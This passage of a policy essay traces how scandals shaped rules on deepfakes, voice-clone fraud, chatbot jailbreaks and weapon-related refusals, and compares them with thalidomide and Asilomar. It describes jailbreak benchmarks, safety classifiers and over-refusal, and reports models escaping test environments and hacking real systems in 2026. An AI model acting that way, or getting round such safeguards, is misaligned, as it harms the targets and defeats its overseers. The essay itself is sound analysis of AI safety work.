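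The hardest legal question may be what a company must know to be liable. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes the law as imposing strict liability, so that a company is liable whether or not it knew of the image or took care to prevent it. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that held booksellers strictly liable for obscene books. It reasoned that a seller at risk for every book would stock only those it had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. xAI could argue that a developer facing strict liability would similarly refuse any request to edit a picture of a person. Minnesota could answer that Grok, unlike a bookseller, makes the material itself. Requiring knowledge or recklessness, as the DEFIANCE Act does, would remove most of this problem, but the state would then have to prove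 what the company knew.

There is some evidence on FIT. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling, so the threat of fines affected the product. Fines may have less effect on an anonymous website in another country. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), xAI says that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people, and the company has begun to sue users who it alleges got around them.

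### Too late, or too broad

Victims' advocates complain that the law came late and targets the wrong people. Deepfake pornography became notorious in December 2017, but no federal crime in the United States covered it until the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Most of the rules punish individuals, often teenagers, after the image exists. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, still found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. The act does not obviously require either store to remove them, because it covers images that users post, not software.

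The criticism that lawmakers acted late is stronger against Congress than against the states. Virginia's law came 15 months after the first press report, which is quick for a criminal statute. One argument against banning the tools is that many have innocent uses. A ban on software that can remove clothing from a picture may also cover programs for fashion, medicine or art, and an open-weight image model has no operator to fine. This argument holds for general image editors but not for an app that advertises undressing women. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of 16 such websites in August 2024 under existing laws, including one on unfair competition, so legislators could have targeted these services without banning general tools.

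Free-speech groups object mainly to the removal duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the Take It Down Act's removal rules cover a wider range of images than its criminal offence does, and that platforms with 48 hours to act will delete images before checking them. The Act protects a platform from liability if it wrongly removes a lawful image in good faith, but it has no penalty for a false request and no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. Politicians and companies could therefore use the Act to get embarrassing but lawful pictures removed. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the criminal offence but also thought the removal duty was open to misuse.

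Supporters can answer that delay harms the victim much more than a mistaken removal harms the person who posted the image. This is probably true for most private images, but it is less convincing for a news photograph that happens to include nudity. Congress left out a counter-notice procedure, which would help with such photographs while doing little to weaken protection against private images.

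These two sets of critics disagree less than they seem to. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future supports the DEFIANCE Act in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* because it considers the bill specific enough to avoid censoring online speech. So the objection is to particular designs, not to protecting people from sexual deepfakes. A rule that makes a culpable person pay damages satisfies both sides, but it does least to get images removed quickly or to restrict the tools that make them, which victims' advocates consider the main gaps.

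### Fraud with a cloned voice or face

If sexual deepfakes drew attention away from other harms, the neglect should be easiest to see in fraud. None of the 2019 state laws mentioned fraud, though criminals were already using cloned voices when the first state laws passed. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a supplier's account because he thought the chief executive of its German parent company was ordering the transfer by phone. Insurers said thieves had imitated the executive's voice with AI.

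The best-known case came in January 2024, the month of the Swift images and the Biden robocall. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message supposedly from the chief financial officer in London about a secret transaction. He suspected a trick until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts. The police said the criminals had probably made the fakes from public video and audio of the real people.

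Such frauds were crimes long before deepfakes existed. Obtaining money by pretending to be someone else is wire fraud in the United States, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and fraud in Britain and Hong Kong. By contrast, many places had no law that clearly covered sexual deepfakes of adults, because older statutes assumed a real photograph of the victim's own body. A specific law against deepfake fraud would have filled a much smaller gap, so its absence in 2019 is weak evidence for NEGLECT.

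The better comparison is between duties on companies that could prevent the harm. For sexual images, US platforms must now act within 48 hours, but no removal deadline can help someone whose money has already gone. Prevention has to come earlier, from the company that clones the voice, the telephone network, the video-call service or the bank. Here the rules are patchy:

- **Phone calls.** The FCC's 2024 ruling covers automated calls with an AI voice, including scams. It lets the FCC and state attorneys general act against callers and telephone companies, but criminals who are already committing wire fraud won't ask for consent.
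- **Impersonation.** An FTC rule in force since April 2024 forbids impersonating a business or a government agency. The FTC proposed to extend it to impersonating individuals, which would cover a cloned grandchild, in February 2024.
- **Bank transfers.** Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most consumers and small businesses that criminals trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The rule applies whether or not the criminal used AI. A company the size of Arup gets nothing from it.
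- **Voices and likenesses.** The proposed NO FAKES Act would create the first federal right over AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, with liability for platforms of up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). Its design suits singers and actors better than fraud victims, since a thief on a private call publishes nothing for a platform to remove.

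The British refund rule may be the best targeted of these, because it gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments whatever trick the criminal used. It came from a long campaign about payment fraud in general, and no notorious deepfake prompted it. Companies that sell voice cloning face few specific duties in the United States. Requiring them to check that a speaker has consented would cost little and would apply before anyone loses money.

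Fraud therefore meets part of NEGLECT. Its victims can use general laws, but the companies that supply the tools have few duties. Victims of sexual deepfakes complained of the same gap until 2026. The evidence that pornography caused the gap for fraud is weak. Legislators gave elections early attention alongside sexual images, and an election scandal prompted the FCC's rule on cloned voices, which helps against scams. Fraud also lacks a public image of the harm. Arup did not confirm that it was the victim until May 2024, about three months after the Hong Kong police described the case without naming the company.

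## Case history: jailbreaks and the refusal of dangerous requests

Unlike fraud with cloned voices, the first jailbreaks of ChatGPT became famous almost immediately. Within days of the chatbot's release, anyone with an account could post a screenshot of it explaining something it was supposed to refuse, but few people could name someone who had been hurt as a result.

### A test anyone could run

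ChatGPT was free, and OpenAI had said it was training the chatbot to decline inappropriate requests, so people immediately tried to make it comply with them. On 2 December 2022, two days after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their results, which included instructions for making a petrol bomb and an illegal drug. By February 2023, CNBC and other outlets were reporting on Reddit users who rewrote their jailbreaks whenever OpenAI blocked them.

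Some users asked about weapons, but many wanted slurs or political rants, much as the users who provoked Tay had. The weapon question probably lasted longer because almost everyone agrees on the right answer. People argue about whether a chatbot should tell a crude joke, but few think it should explain how to build a bomb, and a journalist can quickly tell whether it has refused.

OpenAI's own examples changed in the same direction. In the post that launched ChatGPT, the company illustrated the new model's caution with a question about how to bully someone. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it used a request for bomb-making instructions. It paired this with a question about where to buy cheap cigarettes, which an early version of GPT-4 had refused and the final version answered. So from the start the company also treated over-refusal as a failure.

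By 2025 people were using the same kind of question to compare companies. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, researchers at Cisco sent it 50 harmful requests and reported that it had refused none of them. Cisco's headline was about DeepSeek, but in the same test Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had failed to refuse 96 percent of requests and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86 percent. Soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other on Anthropic's test of whether models give out information about biological weapons.

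### An older worry

The norm against explaining how to build weapons is much older than chatbots. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein campaigned for a federal ban on spreading bomb-making instructions, and Congress passed one in 1999. It covers people who intend the information to be used in a violent federal crime, or who know that the recipient intends this, so libraries and bookshops could go on stocking chemistry books. In a chatbot conversation, that intent usually has to be inferred from a few lines of text.

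Concern about AI and weapons also came before ChatGPT. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and fellow drug discovery researchers reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had used their software to look for harmful compounds to see what would happen. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them, but the paper alarmed people working on arms control.

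In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red team GPT-4, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The company eventually used more than 50 experts, some of them specialists in biological risk and international security, and it included a section on weapons in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. The recruitment began before the public jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks can't have caused it.

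*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt, Kernion and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly 39,000 attempts by paid workers to make Anthropic's models behave badly. The workers chose their own topics. In a sample that the researchers labelled, discrimination and hate speech were the most common, and weapons ranked well down the list. When the paper appeared in August 2022, people still expected a bad chatbot to behave much like Tay.

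Within a year the company was concentrating on biology. In July 2023 it reported spending more than 150 hours over the previous six months working with biosecurity experts, and Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the steps that would-be attackers were missing. The work therefore began at about the time of the first public jailbreaks, but neither the report nor the testimony relied on them. Preventing embarrassing screenshots would not have required hiring biosecurity experts.

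Imprinting explains Anthropic's choice better. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. People who already worried about catastrophes were likely to look for catastrophic misuse once their models became capable enough in biology.

The tools and policies that ordinary users encountered changed more slowly. OpenAI's 2022 moderation tool had categories for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but the company didn't add one for instructions on how to commit a crime until September 2024. Its usage policy had already banned weapons development for some time. The public jailbreaks may have influenced the new category, since a filter for violent content doesn't catch calm, polite instructions. OpenAI didn't give this reason, so this part of the case fails TRACE and passes ORDER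 only on dates.

### Lists of forbidden questions

Researchers needed something more systematic than screenshots, and in 2023 they began to publish lists of harmful requests. One of the first to spread widely was AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions that Andy Zou and colleagues released that July. Other groups adopted it because it was free and easy to use. But its requests were repetitive. Patrick Chao and colleagues counted 24 that asked for bomb-making instructions.

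The scoring was also crude. Many early papers searched the reply for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counted the jailbreak as a success if they found none. A reply that agreed to the request but then gave only nonsense would count as a success, even though it was no help to the user.

Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreaks produce useful answers in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They wrote roughly 300 requests that had specific, checkable answers and scored each reply on how useful it would be to someone with bad intentions. Many jailbreaks that researchers had reported as highly successful scored poorly, partly because some techniques for getting past a refusal also made the model less competent. The screenshots of 2022 likewise showed that the chatbot would answer, but seldom that its answer was useful.

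Later lists were broader. HarmBench, published by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in February 2024, has 510 behaviours, which involve harassment, disinformation, cybercrime and copyright violation as well as chemical and biological weapons. A month later Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test with more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. It measures a model's knowledge, whether or not the model would refuse to share it with a user. That matters for open-weight models, which keep the knowledge after someone removes the refusals.

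### Why the frameworks put weapons first

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do once its models reach a certain level of danger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three frameworks included biological weapons among the few dangers they tracked, and the first two also included chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

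The companies justified the choice by the scale of the possible harm. Anthropic limited its framework to catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and based its levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI used a similar definition. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it set out five conditions for tracking a danger. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from the tracked list and said it would handle that risk through other policies. Fraud would fail at least the last condition, since banks can sometimes recover the money and courts can order repayment.

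These documents treat jailbreaks as a way for a safeguard to fail. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to release a model at its third danger level if expert red teamers could get seriously dangerous help from it. This was a stronger promise than one to carry out red teaming, probably in part because strangers had defeated every chatbot on the market that year. So the public jailbreaks plausibly influenced how companies tested their safeguards but had little to do with the decision to protect against weapons first.

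Governments were asking for the same thing. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. ChatGPT's success had made AI urgent for politicians, which opened what Kingdon calls a policy window. Biosecurity specialists had a proposal ready, and would have had one even if there had been no jailbreaks.

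### From refusal to filters and partial answers

Until 2025, trained refusal was the main protection against dangerous requests. Companies used it for everything from nerve agents to rude poems, and a determined user could often get around it. Companies then built stronger filters for a few severe harms, and OpenAI stopped treating refusal as the default safe answer for everything else.

Anthropic described its version of the filters, constitutional classifiers, in early 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, it permits a recipe for mustard but forbids one for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations, some allowed and some forbidden, and engineers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's messages and the other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it. The filters are supposed to allow ordinary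 chemistry, whereas Microsoft's Zo avoided whole subjects.

Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, covering only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI took a similar precaution in biology that July. It uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model to decide which of them are dangerous.

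OpenAI's other change was to adopt safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training method evaluates the model's answer rather than the user's request. It matters most for dual-use questions, which a student and an attacker might ask in the same words. For requests that raise safety concerns, training gives each reply a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them.

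Some invented scores show the effect of multiplying helpfulness by safety. A complete answer with dangerous detail might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the dangerous steps and suggests a safe alternative might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Over many rounds the model learns to give the third kind of answer. If it does make a mistake, it also has less reason to include every detail.

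OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its older model o3, which it had trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use questions, and when it did break the rules, the violations tended to be less serious. OpenAI was testing its own product, though the result is what one would expect from the method. A harder problem is that scoring one reply at a time could miss a patient user who collects harmless-looking pieces over many conversations. The scores also depend on the grader recognizing which detail is dangerous.

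Safe completions are a step away from the public test of 2022, because a screenshot of a chatbot answering part of a question about explosives doesn't count as a pass or a failure. They should also reduce over-refusal, which researchers have measured separately.

### The withdrawals of June 2026

In June 2026 a jailbreak apparently led a government to act against a model for the first time. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Fable was a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which the company restricted to a small group of users over hacking fears. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying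 Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic said the department's directive did not specify the national security concerns. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, relayed Anthropic's understanding that officials were worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, also reported that officials had found ways past the safeguards.

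Two other accounts complicate the motive. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which suggests that the company's response mattered as much as the flaw. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns that week. Every account that gives a reason for the order includes bypassed safeguards, so the order comes close to passing TRACE, though officials never set out their case in public.

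The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) noted that, as a result, Fable 5 would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. TechDefused's *Anthropic built export controls into the model itself* describes similar rerouting for requests that classifiers flag as being about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or advanced AI development, and says that Anthropic began telling users about it only after a backlash. Sending programmers to a weaker model is milder than refusing their requests, but it still penalizes people who have done nothing wrong.

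*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, took the quick reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but the added safeguards explain the timing equally well.

The dispute also concerned hacking, which had been a secondary subject in the jailbreaks of 2022. This is evidence against the idea that safety rules stay fixed on a technology's first notorious misuse. As models got better at finding software flaws, the company and the government turned their attention to cybersecurity, and Anthropic restricted Mythos before British officials saw a surge in attacks that autumn.

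### A pause in releases

On 30 November 2026 Amodei went further and said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

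The pause has a clear purpose. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named cyberattacks and bioterrorism as the main misuses to fear. In November he wrote that whether people can use an AI system for either depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. A filter's failure to stop jailbreaks matters more as the model behind it becomes more capable. Holding back a product also costs the company money, so the announcement is better evidence of concern than another paragraph in a usage policy.

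But developers' safeguards can only affect people who use those developers' models. Six days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. These frameworks, originally written for red teaming, are programs that direct an AI model through an attack step by step.

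An attacker with an open model may not need a jailbreak, since nobody is checking the requests. If a reseller passes requests to a company's own model, the company's classifiers still screen them, although the company can no longer tell who is asking or usefully ban the customer. Better filters would therefore help against resold access but not against open models.

The agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, told organisations under attack that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. If so, money spent on fixing old software might prevent more of the current harm than money spent on filters. A more capable model would still need good filters, because open models are some months behind the best commercial ones and a delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses.

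Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved no malicious user. According to CyberScoop, models from several companies escaped their internal testing environments that summer, and in some cases hacked real systems, while trying to carry out a task. A list of forbidden questions would not catch this, because nobody asked the models to do it. Companies' frameworks, however, had covered models acting on their own since 2023.

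### What most people who misuse AI actually do

*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Nahema Marchal, Rachel Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, is the best-known attempt to count misuse directly. They collected about 200 reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, mostly from the press, and sorted them by what the person did and why. They separated the use of a system's normal abilities for a bad purpose from attacks on the system itself, such as jailbreaks.

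Nearly nine in ten cases were of the first kind. People faked someone's likeness or voice, invented evidence, or mass-produced misleading text and images, using tools that needed little skill. The most common aim, in 27 percent of cases, was to influence public opinion, followed by making money and committing fraud. Someone who knew about AI misuse only from the debate over jailbreaks would have expected something quite different.

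Press reports miss many cases, as they do in the incident databases, because a man who gets a chatbot to help him with a poison has every reason to keep quiet, while a fake video of a politician is meant to be seen. Jailbreaks may also be absent partly because refusals work. If refusals put off most casual wrongdoers, the remaining cases will be those that refusals don't cover. The data also end in March 2024, when models were much less useful to hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used it against about thirty organisations, getting into a few of them.

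Even with those allowances, the test that jailbreaks made popular favours harms that are obvious from the request. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model often can't determine whether a request is harmful, because that depends on facts it doesn't have. Their example is a phishing email, which looks like any other email from a bank or an employer. People who study refusals will tend to collect clearly dangerous requests, such as one for help building a bomb, rather than requests for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, which could be used for phishing.

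The weapon question could plausibly have drawn attention away from fraud in this way, but there is little direct evidence that it did. The companies run separate teams against fraud and influence operations, and publish reports on the accounts they close. Part of the gap exists because refusal works poorly against fraud, while identity checks, consent rules for cloned voices and rules requiring banks to refund victims work better. One could still ask why the companies publish detailed thresholds for biological weapons but nothing comparable for scams.

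### Rare disasters and common harms

Supporters of the frameworks reply that counting cases is the wrong way to set priorities when one case could kill millions. If, for illustration, unprotected chatbots added a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, though nearly all years would have no incidents. Society can also learn from a fraud and compensate its victims, but it might not get a chance to correct its mistakes after a pandemic.

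Nobody knows the probability. If it is one in ten million, the same calculation gives one expected death a year, and a company would do better to work on almost anything else. The benefit also depends on how much of the risk the safeguard removes. If half the would-be attackers can turn to an open model, filters on commercial models remove at most half of the risk.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. It then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Sceptics of the risk from AI conclude that a lack of written instructions was never the main obstacle. Those who worry about AI answer that the cult lacked a patient expert adviser, available at any hour. A randomised trial has since tested how much chatbots help novices in a laboratory.

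The kind of misuse that testers had been looking for eventually happened on a small scale. On 1 January 2025 a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Police described no jailbreak, and the case led to no identifiable law or safeguard. The companies introduced the stricter biology filters a few months later, but justified them by what their models might soon be able to do.

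## Comparison with three older technologies

Tay, the gorilla label, deepfake pornography and the ChatGPT jailbreaks are all famous, and case histories of famous events can't show how often scandals shape rules. Suppose a hundred new technologies each have a scandal, and ten of the scandals lead to lasting rules. People might remember nine of those ten, because the rules keep reminding them, but only six of the other ninety. A study of the fifteen remembered scandals would then find that 60 percent led to rules, when the true rate is 10 percent.

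Causation can also run the other way. People who want a rule may publicise an event to get the rule passed, so the event becomes famous partly because of their campaign.

Adding three older cases doesn't solve either problem, since historians remember them partly for their rules. But the cases' outcomes are known, and they began in different ways. US drug law changed after a real disaster, scientists wrote rules for genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone, and bitcoin became notorious for drug dealing while its users were losing money in other ways.

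### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) owed its main power over medicines to an earlier scandal. In 1937 a company sold sulfanilamide, an anti-infective drug, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company had tested the product's taste and colour but not its safety, because no law required safety tests. After patients died, Congress revived stalled bills and passed the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe. But the FDA notes that a company could start selling a drug if the agency didn't act within 60 days.

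In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug prices and heard about enormous markups, according to FDA historian John Swann in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. A former drug company executive complained about misleading advertising and said some of the products didn't work. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that dealt with prices and gave the FDA more control over drug research. The industry, the American Medical Association and some members of his own party opposed it, and the White House didn't support it at first.

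Thalidomide was a sedative from the German company Chemie Grünenthal. Companies sold it in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, and many doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused between 8,000 and 10,000 cases of birth defects, often stunted or missing limbs, and an unknown number of stillbirths. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, after a German paediatrician and an Australian gynaecologist had independently linked it to the birth defects.

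Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States. The William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, found its evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research. She kept asking for more data while the company complained to her superiors. The 1938 law therefore kept the drug off the market, but it had a gap in its rules for drug trials. *Orphans in the Market* explains that a company could send an experimental drug to any qualified investigator as long as the label said it was experimental. Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. Swann puts the number of American babies with thalidomide limb defects at about 17. In about seven of these cases, the parents had brought the drug from abroad.

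In the spring of 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, told Congress about them. The New York Times and the Associated Press reported this briefly, but coverage soon stopped. In July Kefauver's staff, whose bill was in trouble, leaked the story of Kelsey's resistance to the Washington Post, which put it on the front page. Newspapers everywhere then picked it up. Congress passed the bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Little about the drug had changed between April and July. Kefauver's staff were what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, and they were partly responsible for thalidomide's notoriety in America.

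Some of the law addressed the thalidomide trial directly. It gave the FDA closer control over trials, required patients' informed consent, and ended automatic approval after 60 days. But its most important provision required companies to prove that a drug worked, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. According to the FDA, the law also gave it new powers over manufacturing and prescription drug advertising, and ordered it to check the effectiveness of every drug it had approved since 1938. The FDA links the proof requirement to the scandal by reasoning that no drug is truly safe unless it also works. This is sound, since a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, but the demand for proof came from the hearings that began in 1959. The law passes TRACE. On ORDER, the scandal explains why a struggling bill passed in 1962, but much less of what was in it.

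Other countries had far more thalidomide victims. West Germany and Britain also made comprehensive reforms, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*, but Britain's Medicines Act came in 1968 and West Germany's main reform in 1976. The United States, with about 17 cases, acted within three months of the newspaper story. The size of the harm can't explain why it acted faster, but it might have done so because a bill was ready and its sponsor was looking for an opportunity.

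The requirement to prove effectiveness has lasted for more than sixty years, though Congress has adjusted the law around it. Trials became so costly that companies neglected drugs for rare diseases, and in 1983 Congress created incentives to develop them. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1962 law a product of regulatory panic that entrenched animal testing. It notes that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. That is a fair criticism of how well animal testing suited the problem, although the drug does cause birth defects in some rabbits. But the bill followed more than two years of hearings, so "panic" describes it poorly.

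### The price scandal that left no rule

Kefauver had begun with drug prices, and the markups were themselves a scandal. But Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition before it passed the bill. Fifty years later, Greene and Podolsky found in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* that many of the issues those provisions covered were still unresolved. In 1984 Congress made it much easier to sell generic copies, and in 2022 it let Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, negotiate some prices.

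This scandal had nearly everything that should lead to a rule, including a powerful sponsor, public hearings and a drafted bill. But it also had a well-organised opponent with a lot of money at stake, while the people who overpaid were scattered and had no single event to point to. Thalidomide may have made things worse for them, because once the debate was about birth defects, a senator could vote for drug reform without touching prices. If so, a later scandal pushed aside the harm that had prompted the bill. Counting laws would not reveal this neglect, since a law did pass.

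Even this example has the selection problem, because historians know about the price provisions mainly through the famous law that Congress cut them from. Scandals that led to no law are harder to find.

### Recombinant DNA and rules made in advance

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to test whether *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, would take up genes from a monkey virus that could turn human cells in a dish malignant. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg eventually called the experiment off. As the technique got easier, more scientists worried. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to suspend the riskiest experiments until a conference could assess them.

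About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes Berg's recollection that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk, which gave participants an option between banning everything and allowing everything.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. Minimal-risk experiments needed only the normal precautions of a hospital laboratory, such as wearing a coat and not eating at the bench. High-risk ones needed airlocks, filtered exhaust air and a shower before leaving. The statement also recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and putting off some experiments, such as copying DNA from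 highly dangerous germs. It called for stricter standards at first and continual reassessment as knowledge improved.

Four or five people raised their hands against the statement, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. Formal guidelines followed in June 1976.

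The dangers of recombinant DNA turned out to be small. Further workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true. Fredrickson (1991), who was director of NIH at the time, dates the first real relaxation of the rules to the end of 1978 in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revised guidelines also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. Twenty years after the conference, Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, that good high schools taught them, and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. Both had helped to organise Asilomar, so they had reason to judge it kindly, but the safety record supports their account.

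The rules didn't loosen steadily. In 1975 an NIH committee produced a draft weaker than the Asilomar recommendations, then tightened the draft after 48 biologists signed a protest. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. According to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, the guidelines bind institutions through conditions on federal research money and don't have the force of a regulation. This probably made them easier to revise, since NIH could change them without waiting for Congress. They also had a provision for amendment from the start, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By contrast, Google announced no date for reviewing its removal of the gorilla label.

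Asilomar's critics have a better case on scope. The organisers left weapons and ethics off the agenda. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications seemed too remote. Weapons had another forum in the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025), but crops had none. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the scientists thought about accidental escapes but never considered the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later caused bitter disputes over genetically modified food. Berg and Singer, by contrast, complain that regulators went on treating plants made with recombinant DNA more strictly than conventionally bred plants, whose genetic changes nobody had identified.

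The rules also left out ordinary germs, which had already killed people. In March 1973 a technician caught smallpox from a London laboratory and passed it on, and two people died. NIH had laboratories dedicated to scientists who had died of infections they caught at work. None of these deaths involved genetic engineering. Peterson finds that the smallpox scare made the British public more supportive of the moratorium, even though the moratorium covered a different kind of research.

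The committee that oversaw the guidelines took on new risks, but all of them involved the same technique. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, its original work was winding down by 1982, and it moved on to experiments that put genes into human patients. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH exempted some experiments while extending the guidelines to gene therapy and releases into the environment.

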